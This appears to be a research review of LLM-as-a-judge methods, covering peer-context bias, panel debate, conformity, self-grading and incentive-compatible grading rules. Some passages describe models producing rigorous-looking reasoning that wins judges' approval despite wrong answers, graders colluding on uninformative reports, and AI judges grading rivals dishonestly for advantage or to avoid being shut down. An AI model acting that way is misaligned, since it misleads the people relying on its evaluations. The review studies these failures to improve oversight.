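Here θ_i is the quality of the answer and β_j is the judge's severity. The multiplier α_j is the judge's discrimination, or how strongly its ratings respond to differences in quality. The last term applies only to informed ratings. In it, d_i is +1 if all the peers were right, 0 if they were split and −1 if they were all wrong, and γ_j is how strongly and in which direction the judge reacts. Cut-off points then convert μ into a probability for each of the five ratings. The model closely resembles the Rasch model in Sunkavalli's essay audit, except that it adds the peer-context term and lets judges differ in discrimination.

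On TruthfulQA, the small Mistral judge had a γ of +0.64. This multiplies its odds of giving any particular rating or higher by e^0.64, or about 1.9, when all the peers are right, and divides them by 1.9 when all are wrong. If this judge has a 50% chance of giving an answer a 4 or 5 when judging blind, the chance becomes about 65% with correct peers and 35% with wrong ones. The Gemma judge's γ of −0.33 has the opposite effect, making the chance about 42% with correct peers and 58% with wrong ones.

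| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | γ on MMLU-Pro | γ on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | | |

The OpenAI judges' values come from separate fits, so only their direction can be compared with the others. All 12 open-weight estimates kept their sign when ratings of answers by models from the judge's own family were removed, so judges favouring their own family doesn't explain the directions.

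The negative values are odd because they mean a judge rated an answer lower when all the peers were right. This may be a contrast effect, in which an answer looks worse beside correct statements and better beside false ones. We can't confirm this from the model, because d_i records what the peers said but not whether the answer agreed with them. For the same reason, a positive γ does not prove that a judge follows its peers.

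The model also has no term for a shift that occurs regardless of what the peers say. A judge that took half a point off every answer shown with a discussion could have a γ near zero. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a general drop of this kind when judges saw a failed attempt.

The choice of judge can change the conclusion of a comparison between multi-agent systems. An informed Mistral judge would exaggerate the harm that wrong peers do, while an informed Gemma judge would understate it. Averaging the two could cancel much of the distortion, but only by luck, and readers couldn't tell from the average that both judges had reacted.

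Judges still disagree when the peer context is hidden. In blind grading, the four open-weight judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.235, far below the usual threshold of 0.80. Guerra and colleagues therefore checked whether the judges could recognise quality at all, using the benchmarks' correct and incorrect answers. Without an answer key, the judges gave correct answers an average of 1.59 points more than wrong ones (3.91 versus 2.32). With the correct answer in the prompt, the gap was 3.30 points (4.90 versus 1.60).

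The larger gap is close to a best case, because the correct answer was identical to the key and the judge only had to notice the match. The smaller gap is more informative about the experiment, in which judges had no key when they graded the agents' answers. Without a key, judges gave about a quarter of the correct answers a 3 or lower. The statistical model still passed all its technical checks, because they test whether its estimates are stable, not whether the ratings reflect quality.

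### Work that looks rigorous to a blind judge

Hiding other agents' opinions from a judge may not remove their influence, because peer pressure may already have changed how the agent being judged presents its work. Shehata and Li (2026) argue in *The Formalism Trap* that models under such pressure write reasoning that looks rigorous, and that judges reward it even when the answer is wrong. Their experiment put the peer pressure on the models that did the work, although the paper's subtitle is about whether consensus blinds the judges.

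GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22,500 attempts at general questions, software problems and conversation tasks. The prompts contained misleading material and described a group of other models, but no other models took part. A judge from a different model family rated each attempt without being told the experimental condition.

Shehata and Li compare two parts of the assessment. One is a score E, from 1 to 5, for how well the reasoning supports its claims. The other, A, is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between them is

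D = (E − 1)/4 − A

D is 1 when an attempt has a wrong answer and the top score for evidence. Shehata and Li call a case "evaluator capture" when D is above 0.5, which happens only if the answer is wrong and the judge gives its evidence a 4 or 5. About 8.7% of attempts met this definition. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the rhetorical moves in each attempt, and the researchers used the labels to predict which cases were captured. The predictions scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels for conforming to the group were among the strongest predictors.

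The prediction is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 3 Flash could see the judge's scores and the accuracy result when it wrote the labels, one of which was "evaluator capture" itself. The labels may therefore partly restate the outcome they are supposed to predict. A count of lists, code blocks and brackets, which did not depend on any model's opinion, correlated at only 0.16 with the labels for showy procedure.

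A high D isn't always a grading error either. Careful reasoning can go wrong at the last step, so a judge may be right both to give it 4 for evidence and to mark the answer wrong. The study shows that judges from strong model families sometimes give failed attempts high marks for evidence, but it does not establish that imitating a consensus earns those marks. Researchers could test that by adding or removing appeals to other agents in the same piece of reasoning and having a blind judge grade both versions.

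### When history is evidence

There is a reasonable case for showing judges earlier comments and scores. In a revision loop, a judge needs the previous comments to check whether the writer dealt with them. Earlier scores in real systems are also informative, because work that failed last time is more likely than other work to be weak now. A grader that is unsure about an answer should give that some weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't tell the judges that the prior scores were random, so some of the adjustment may have been sensible.

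But a sensible adjustment depends on the content of the evidence. An earlier score of 3.9 suggests much better work than a 1.0, yet GPT-4.1 responded to both in nearly the same way on the creative-writing text. Even where the adjustment is sensible, the system must not later average the judge's score with the earlier one as if the two were independent.

Showing a judge earlier gradings of other answers may be safer than showing it earlier gradings of the answer it is scoring, since gradings of other answers can help it use the scale without suggesting a verdict. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four answers to each of about 1,750 questions by scoring them one at a time. Adding one scored example from another question raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%, depending on the example. An example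 from a different category of task also helped, so the benefit probably came from seeing how to use the scale. Averaging eight gradings raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding the example as well made practically no difference.

A judge can also reuse notes from earlier cases instead of scores. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4.1 judge compared pairs of answers to questions about images. Whenever its verdict changed with the order of the answers, it graded the pair again with a prompt that it kept rewriting from its notes on earlier pairs of this kind. Consistency between the two orders rose from 80% to 94% on one benchmark and from 86% to 95% on the other.

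Consistency could hardly have fallen, because the method regraded only the inconsistent pairs. A fairer test is accuracy with each pair shown in a single order, which rose from 62.9% to 67.6% and from 80.8% to 83.6%. These figures imply that the judge got roughly 74% and 65% of the inconsistent pairs right, respectively, where guessing would get half. But some of the gain came from writing a separate prompt for each pair, which helps even without lessons from earlier pairs. The results also depended on the order in which the pairs arrived, so Jwa and colleagues averaged three random orders. The method could therefore lead two copies of the same judge to grade the same answer differently because they had practised on different cases.

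A specific criticism that the judge can check against the work could help more than any other kind of history. Neither Kapetanovic and colleagues nor Guerra and colleagues tested this, because the histories they used contained verdicts or claims without supporting reasons. Criticism can also mislead a judge. In Zhang and Yang's tests, both Qwen judges marked down clean proposals for another proposal's flaws, though the newer judge did so much less.

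### Grading blind first and informed second

Guerra and colleagues suggest that future judges could rate an answer blind and then report whether the peer context changes the rating. They compare this to clinical trials, in which assessors often don't know which treatment each patient received. They have not tested the procedure as a remedy.

A system could grade each answer with and without the history in two separate calls. The first gives the judge only the task, the answer and the rubric, and the software stores the grade. The second adds the history. If both calls shared one conversation, the judge's input for the second grade would include the blind grade as an earlier score, so the software should compare the grades afterwards. It should also repeat both calls on at least a sample of answers, because even two blind grades of the same answer can differ by chance.

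Suppose a code change gets a 4 in each of three blind gradings and a 3 in each of three informed ones, and the history includes a comment that the program crashes on an empty file. Someone can test this by running the program. If it crashes, the blind judge missed a real fault and the lower grade should stand. If it doesn't, or if the history contains only an old score, the blind grade is better.

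Checking every disagreement this way would take a lot of work, so a team could test the judge once on answers of known quality. If the informed grades separate good answers from bad ones better than the blind grades do, the history is helping that judge with that kind of work. Guerra and colleagues did not show judges the peers' statements when the judges rated the answers of known quality, so their results can't show whether peer context made the judges more or less accurate.

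Until a team has run such a test, it makes sense to use the blind grade to decide on acceptance and compare systems. The informed judge can still write the feedback for the next revision, since it can see which faults earlier comments raised.

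## Panels of judges that vote separately or confer

Blind grading stops a judge from seeing other agents' opinions, but it doesn't prevent the judge's own mistakes. Many teams therefore use a panel of several judges, whose verdicts the software combines. The judges can vote separately, or they can confer by reading one another's verdicts and revising their own before the final count.

### How many votes a panel is worth

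Combining judges cancels their errors only if they err on different answers. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m judges with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

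With r = 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number, m, can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The formula also leaves out any severity that all the judges share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. These three tasks each had 1,000 items with 100 human labels per item, and the majority label counted as correct. A fourth task, RewardBench, has pairs of answers with a known preference.

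| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The average correlation between judges on MNLI was 0.391. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes, and adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise that to only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong.

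Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

The best single judge is a demanding comparison because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it. The average judge got 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel, so a team with no labelled examples still has a reason to use a panel rather than pick a judge at random. However, Feng and colleagues also found only small gains from combining three judges.

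Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make them independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, including Claude and Gemini at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes helped little, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

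### The case for letting judges confer

If only one judge in seven notices a real fault and the panel votes separately, the other six outvote that judge. In a discussion, the judge could point out the fault and the others could look again.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. Its agents all ran on the same OpenAI model but had different personas, and they took turns commenting on two answers to a question. On 80 open-ended questions, agreement with the human verdict rose from 53.8% for a single GPT-3.5 judge to 60.0% for the group, a gain of five questions. With GPT-4 it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two questions. When every GPT-3.5 agent had the same role prompt, the gain disappeared, and longer discussions brought no clear improvement. Chan and colleagues didn't test whether the same personas would have done as well by voting without a discussion.

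*Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives the personas from research papers. Its system, MAJ-Eval, uses a language model to extract from the papers the groups with a stake in a task, such as teachers and parents, and what each group cares about. Agents in each group grade alone and then debate, and the system averages the groups' final scores. Chen and colleagues tested it on 70 question-answer pairs for children's stories and 102 summaries of medical research. On most criteria, its scores correlated better with expert ratings than did scores from two text-similarity measures, a single judge and ChatEval. It did best on criteria that require knowledge of the field, such as whether a question suits young children, and less well on grammar.

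Chen and colleagues compared the agents' scores from before and after the debate to see what it contributed. Agreement with the experts improved in 15 of 20 stakeholder groups. In one group where it fell, the debate had led the agents to criteria that the human experts hadn't been asked to consider. This is better evidence that discussion helps than the comparison with ChatEval, where the personas also differed. But the agents might have improved just by reconsidering their scores. Agreement was also measured as a correlation, which couldn't show whether debate had made the agents harsher.

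In CollabEval (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judges first grade independently and confer only if they disagree. If they still disagree after up to three rounds of discussion, a stronger model decides. The tests used 1,600 news summaries and two sets of 1,000 paired chatbot answers. On the two sets of pairs, CollabEval matched the human verdict 60.2% and 51.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% and 50.5% for the best single judge. On the summaries, it was slightly ahead on relevance, coherence and fluency, but Mistral Large alone beat it on consistency with the article, by 55.9% to 48.2%.

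These gains are too small to justify much extra cost, and Qian and colleagues report no comparison with a simple majority vote. CollabEval also beat a round table, in which each judge saw the previous judge's assessment from the start, by 2.5 and 2.8 points on the pairs. The judges' independent first votes may explain this, though CollabEval also used the stronger model to settle disputes.

### Debate and existing biases

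In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether conferring makes judges less biased. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and a second collection of human preferences, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. The changes were swapping the order of the two answers, padding one of them, adding a claim that most people preferred one, and telling the judge to reason first.

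In the debate version, a judge gave a verdict, a critic responded and the judge could revise. Consistency fell sharply after the first exchange and hardly recovered. When DeepSeek-V3 was both judge and critic on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were reordered fell from 82.1% to 71.5% after the first exchange and was 71.7% after three rounds. The other three models also became less consistent on all four tests.

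Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias, but it could partly be chance. A debate has more steps at which the outcome can change at random, and their measure doesn't subtract how often an identical debate would end differently if it were rerun. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which can change a sound verdict as easily as a biased one.

A meta-judge, which read several independent verdicts and either picked one or wrote its own, did better. Its consistency was usually within about two percentage points of a single judge's, and sometimes exceeded it when the panel was larger. When GPT-4o-mini was the meta-judge and read four judges' verdicts, consistency under a change of order rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the second collection.

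Ma and colleagues also tried a critic modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 79.3% without debate. After three rounds of debate, it was 64.8% with an ordinary copy of itself as the critic and 83.1% with the modified critic. For Llama 3.3 70B, the modified critic only brought consistency back to about its level without debate on MT-Bench, and on the other collection consistency stayed below that level.

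### A strict judge paired with a lenient one

Some designers give judges opposing roles, hoping their biases will balance. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a strict and a lenient judge score a text separately, then revise their scores over four rounds after reading each other's scores and reasons. The final score was the average of the two. Six models each played both roles on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries. People had rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the essays' human scores to a five-point scale. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores.

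| Protocol | Error, essays | Mean score, essays | Error, summaries | Mean score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | 3.49 | | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 3.57 | 0.498 | 4.23 |
| Two neutral judges confer | 0.733 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges confer | 0.935 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 3.83 |
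| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 3.67 |

The strict and lenient pair did clearly worse than a single judge. Most of the added error came from their roles, because two neutral judges who went through the same rounds of discussion added much less. On essays, the error was 0.291 higher than a single judge's with the opposed pair, but only 0.089 higher with the neutral pair. On summaries, the neutral pair's error was almost no higher than a single judge's.

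The strict judge had more influence, so the opposing roles didn't cancel out. Averaging the two judges' separate scores would have given means of about 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries, but after the judges conferred, the means were 2.90 and 3.83. Perhaps the strict judge had more influence because it is easier to point to a fault in a text than to show that it has none.

Song and colleagues describe the lenient prompt as having only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measure both effects from the human average. Compared with the single judge, the lenient prompt raised the mean score by 0.23 on essays and 0.29 on summaries, while the strict prompt lowered it by 0.61 and 0.26. The two prompts were therefore about equally strong on summaries, yet the strict judge still prevailed. The lenient judge's low error doesn't make leniency a good general policy, because the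 human scores here were high and the lenient judge ranked the texts slightly less well than the single judge did.

Anchoring on the other judge's score doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers hid the scores and showed only the reasons, the judges' final scores were further apart and the error increased.

Conferring also changed the ranking of the texts. The strict prompt alone barely affected the rank correlation with human scores, which went from 0.504 to 0.499 on essays, so its effect was mostly a shift in the scale's origin that a team could correct by recalibrating. After the opposed judges conferred, the correlation fell to 0.424, and recalibration can't reverse that drop. Even when neutral judges conferred, it fell to 0.451 on essays, mainly because of two of the Gemma models. Discussion itself can therefore harm rankings somewhat, even when it hardly affects the average score.

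The type of role and the test format may explain why these results seem to contradict ChatEval, where agents needed different roles to improve at all. Many personas specify what a judge should look for, whereas "strict" and "lenient" specify how high it should score. ChatEval's main test also compared two answers at a time, so a harsher agent would have marked both down.

### Agreement without better verdicts

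A panel's disagreements are useful because they show which verdicts need checking. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how debate affects these disagreements. Seven judges from different providers decided whether programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which they saw one another's verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning. The right answers came from a full set of tests, whose results the judges never saw.

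On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5% of the time before the debate, 95.2% after one round, and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and 16 of those votes were split. Afterwards it was wrong on 22, and all of those votes were unanimous.

Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing a single vote can change the verdict of a panel of seven only when the split is 4 to 3. The replacement corrected the verdict on two programs before the debate and on none after one round.

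The controls suggest a cause other than the judges persuading one another. Shu repeated the first round with less information and compared the results on 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
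| The real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Most of the convergence happened without any contact between the judges. When asked to look again, they tended to settle on the same verdict, as one would expect of judges with similar habits. Seeing the other judges' real verdicts added six points to the convergence, and seeing their reasoning added another 4.3. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the judges who changed their minds moved towards the majority Shu had shown them. Some would probably have moved that way anyway, since most of the random verdicts were "correct" and most of the programs were in fact correct.

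These programs were easier than average. Shu dropped a program whenever any judge's reply was unreadable, and close votes were much more common among the dropped programs. One judge caused most of the drops, and the convergence was just as clear without that judge. A smaller test on mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

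Debate among judges erases the record of their initial disagreement only if the software discards their first votes. A system can store those votes, send the cases where they differ for checking, and let the judges confer afterwards.

### Persuasion, conformity and second thoughts

When a judge adopts another's verdict, it may have found the reasons convincing or may only have followed the others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, modelled such changes with two quantities. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. Their model gives each possible verdict a score:

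score = model's general preference + how well the verdict fits the dispute + α × (1 if the model chose it last round) + γ × (number of times other models have chosen it)

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. The first coefficient, α, measures inertia, or how strongly a judge sticks to its previous verdict. The second, γ, measures conformity, or how strongly a judge follows the panel's votes. If γ were 0.7, each additional vote for a verdict would roughly double that verdict's odds against the alternatives. The full model uses separate values of γ for votes in earlier rounds and votes in the current one.

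When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. Paired with Claude, it did so in 3.1% of disputes, while Claude did so in 28.2%. The two initially disagreed in only 33.9% of disputes, so Claude changed its verdict in about five of every six disagreements and GPT-4.1 in about one of eleven. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% of disputes and Gemini in 41.2%.

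When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both conformed heavily to earlier answers. The order of speaking strongly affected the verdicts, so a panel's designer could change them by changing which model answers first. GPT-4.1's resistance to changing its verdict in the other format seems to have depended on giving that verdict before seeing the others' answers.

Conformity in this model includes persuasion, because the AI models read one another's explanations as well as their verdicts. The disputes have no agreed answers, so nobody can count how many changes of verdict were corrections.

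Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o independently answer 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions, which have correct answers. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The copies were solving problems rather than grading work, but the method would suit judges too.

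Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered them without seeing another agent's. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 960 (29.3%) switched to another agent's answer when the agent saw only the answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Another 487 switched only when the agent also saw the reasoning, and these are the most likely cases of persuasion.

| Kind of change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
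|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing answers only | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Following the others corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, so conformity isn't always harmful. Persuasion can also make answers worse, since the changes that required reasoning produced slightly more new errors than corrections.

Some of both would have happened by chance. A model that kept its answer after one request to reconsider might change it after another, and in a separate test GPT-4o gave different answers to identical questions in 22.4% of pairs. The rates also depend heavily on the model. On the same exam, reconsidering alone changed about 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's, so the GPT-4o figures can't serve as a baseline for other judges.

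In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of four peers had the right answer. Agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct agent therefore seldom persuaded the others, although the main argument for conferring is that one judge can point out what the others missed.

Seeing one another's answers and reasoning did not make the group more accurate than reconsidering alone. Majority-vote accuracy over all the questions was 76.2% at first and 77.4% after the agents reconsidered, whether or not they saw the others' responses. The exchange corrected as many majority verdicts as it spoiled.

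### When to let a panel confer

Conferring is most useful when judges can check one another's claims. If one judge reports a bug, the others can test the report by running the program, so the number of judges on each side no longer matters. A definite answer isn't enough if the judges can't check it. The programs in Shu's study were either correct or not, but the judges couldn't run them, and the debate corrected only two of the panel's 24 errors.

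The judges should vote before they see one another's views, and the software should keep those votes. Across all 600 of Shu's programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4-to-3 votes and 85.5% of the others. A team with a limited budget for tests or human review should therefore spend most of it on close votes. It should also check a sample of the unanimous votes, since Kohli's judges were sometimes all wrong.

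Judges on a panel can have different roles, such as examining security or readability, but no role should instruct a judge to be harsh or generous. A team that wants a stricter standard can raise the pass mark, which affects every verdict in a predictable way.

None of these experiments tested the strongest current models, and none showed that conferring works better than having the same judges reconsider alone and vote again. A team can compare the two on its own labelled examples before paying for discussions. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, having judges reconsider alone instead of conferring would have used 36% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, with no loss of accuracy.

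## Agents that grade their peers and learn from what was accepted

The panels described so far only graded work that others had produced. In many agent systems, agents both produce work and grade their peers' work, and they later see which work passed. An agent may then let concern for its own result influence how it grades, and may treat accepted work as a guide to what it is allowed to do.

### Twelve models that set, sit and mark an exam

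In *Agents-as-Peers*, 12 commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, graded one another's answers to 420 questions. Each model wrote 35 of the questions, which covered factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. The models received web search results only when answering questions about current events, not when judging. Excluding self-scores, each condition had 55,440 judgments (12 judges × 11 peers × 420 questions).

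Nobody edited the questions, and a human annotator found only 346 distinct tasks among the 420. Six models had submitted the same puzzle about machines making widgets, and five had asked for the capital of Australia. The repeats don't favor any model, since all of them answered every question, but the ranking rests on less evidence than 420 distinct questions would provide. Models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions, on average.

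The three rounds of grading let Margalit and colleagues isolate two effects:

identity effect = score with names shown − score with names hidden (order shuffled in both)

position effect = score in a fixed order − score in a shuffled order (names hidden in both)

Each model's average in a condition comes from 4,620 peer scores, so chance should barely affect it. Better-known models got higher scores when the judges could see their names. The position effects include the 0.39-point advantage of the first slot, which always held the same model.

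A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, tested whether the supposed author's name affects code review. Three open-weight models chose between merging a piece of code and testing it first, and only the author's name changed. When the name was one of Google's Gemma models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b switched 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. But it was least likely to merge code attributed to "an external assistant", a label with no reputation. With English instructions, Qwen3.6 was 19 percentage points more likely to merge code attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 than code with no name. Invented names raised the likelihood by 8 points, so some of the effect came from seeing any name. With Polish instructions, the Claude name added only 3 points.

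The three reviewers ranked the names differently, so no single correction for famous names would work, and hiding the name is simpler. The experiment used only 63 pairs of code samples, and the reviewers ran with their reasoning mode turned off, so the effects may differ in size for other reviewers.

### Self-grading, severity and agreement

The self-grading gap is the score a model gives its own answers minus the average score its peers give them. It was positive for most of the 12 models, close to zero for some and negative for a few. In *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), Caura.ai, the company behind the protocol, published exact figures for a later run with five newer models and 100 questions. The judges could not see any names.

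| Model | Average score from peers | Self-grading gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.87 | +0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.17 | +0.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.11 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 | 7.98 | +1.32 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.64 | −0.55 |

GPT-5.6 looks by far the most biased towards itself, partly because it scores generously in general. It gave other models' answers the highest average score of any judge, 8.29, while Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest, 7.40. If each judge adds a constant amount to every score it gives, the published averages imply that both models should have given their own answers about 8.4. GPT-5.6 gave itself 9.29 and Claude Opus 5 gave itself 9.15, about 0.85 and 0.7 points more than expected. Under that assumption, the two models favored themselves to a similar degree, and Opus's strictness hid most of its self-preference.

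A model may favor its own answers because it recognizes its style, or because it makes the same factual errors when grading as when writing. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. If repeated errors are the cause, excluding self-ratings is only a partial remedy, since other models may make the same errors.

Among the 12 models, those with higher peer scores tended to be stricter judges (r = −0.685), though Margalit and colleagues caution that this doesn't show stricter judges to be more accurate. Part of the correlation arises because self-ratings are excluded. The best model never grades its own answers, which are the best in the set, so the average score it gives is lower. In the five-model run, this accounts for roughly 0.18 of the 0.89-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The effect should be smaller with 12 models.

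Across the 66 pairs of judges, scores had an average correlation of 0.609. That is moderate, but averaging the judges' scores makes the panel's scores much more reliable. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the scores of two panels of 11 such judges would have a correlation of about 0.94. The judges could still share a bias, but peer scores also correlated with accuracy, at 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on 611 school mathematics problems.

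Self-scores reached only 0.538 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.904 for peer scores, but this comparison puts self-scores at a disadvantage. Almost the same 11 judges produce every peer score, so their severity largely cancels out when the models are ranked. Each self-score comes from a different judge with its own scale, so some of the gap could reflect differences in severity. A fairer test would correct for these first.

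### Graders with something to gain

*Agents-as-Peers* did not reward models for outranking one another. If it had, they would have had an incentive to grade dishonestly even with self-ratings excluded, because each judge in the five-model run supplied a quarter of every rival's score. GPT-5.6 could have moved from fourth place to second by taking one point off every score it gave Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, which would have lowered their overall scores to about 7.92 and 7.86, though nothing suggests that it did.

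Economists and computer scientists study this problem as impartial selection. A selection rule is impartial if an agent's own votes can't change its chance of winning. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) mention AI systems that vote on one another's alignment as one application. They consider it naive to expect honest reports from a system that could be destroyed as a result of the vote. They prove theorems but didn't test whether language models vote strategically.

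*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) works out how much impartiality limits the choice of a single winner. Suppose agents A and B nominate each other. One of them, say A, wins with a probability of at most one half. If A withdraws its nomination of B, A becomes the only agent with a nomination. But under an impartial rule, an agent's own nominations can't change its chance of winning, so A still wins at most half the time. No impartial rule can therefore guarantee a winner with more than half the nominations of the most popular agent, on average.

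A rule that reaches this limit goes through the agents one at a time in random order, keeping track of the current leader. For each new agent, it counts only nominations from agents earlier in the order, excluding the current leader. The new agent takes the lead if it has more nominations than the leader. An agent's vote counts only after that agent can no longer win, so it gains nothing by voting dishonestly.

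Outside advice can reduce the loss. In the version by Cembrano and colleagues, a model that isn't a candidate predicts the winner, and the rule places that agent last so that nearly all its nominations count. If every agent nominates exactly one other, the rule always selects a most-nominated agent when the prediction is right, and still guarantees half the maximum number of nominations when it is wrong. These guarantees concern only nominations, so if the agents share a mistaken view of good work, an impartial rule will still select the wrong winner.

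### Why paying for agreement fails

A grader may also be careless rather than dishonest. Rewarding graders for agreeing with one another, as a designer might do when there is no answer key, can make this worse. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two graders who read the work both find it good 40% of the time, both find it bad 30% of the time, and otherwise disagree. If each match earns 1 point, honest graders score 0.70 points on average. If both always say "good", they score 1 point every time without reading anything.

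Peer prediction is a family of rules that reward informative reports when the correct answer is unknown. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed one in 2013 in which two graders assess a shared answer and also assess different answers separately. The graders earn 1 point if their reports on the shared answer match and lose 1 point if their reports on two different answers match. Each honest grader says "good" 55% of the time, so reports on unrelated answers match with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505.

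| What both graders do | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is now agreement beyond chance, the same quantity as the top line of Cohen's kappa. Always saying "good" earns nothing.

This rule assumes that a grader sees only "good" or "bad". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, let graders form an impression anywhere on a continuous scale and report "high" if it exceeds a pass mark or "low" if it doesn't. In their example, impressions average 0 and the designer sets the pass mark at 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high". But another grader's impression will probably be closer to the average, and has only about a 48% chance of exceeding 0.1. If graders are rewarded only for agreeing,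 "low" is the better report.

Once graders near the line switch, the effective pass mark rises to, say, 0.13, and graders just above the new mark have the same reason to switch. The mark keeps rising until everyone reports "low" whatever they see. A pass mark below the average falls instead until everyone reports "high". A small shift in the standard can therefore leave the reports unable to distinguish better work from worse, even though neither the work nor the graders' impressions have changed. The Dasgupta–Ghosh penalty can prevent this collapse, but in many cases only one pass mark is then stable. The distribution of impressions determines that mark, so the designer can't choose how strict the graders will be.

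Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models' answers rather than their grades. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model earns

log(probability with its answer) − log(probability without it)

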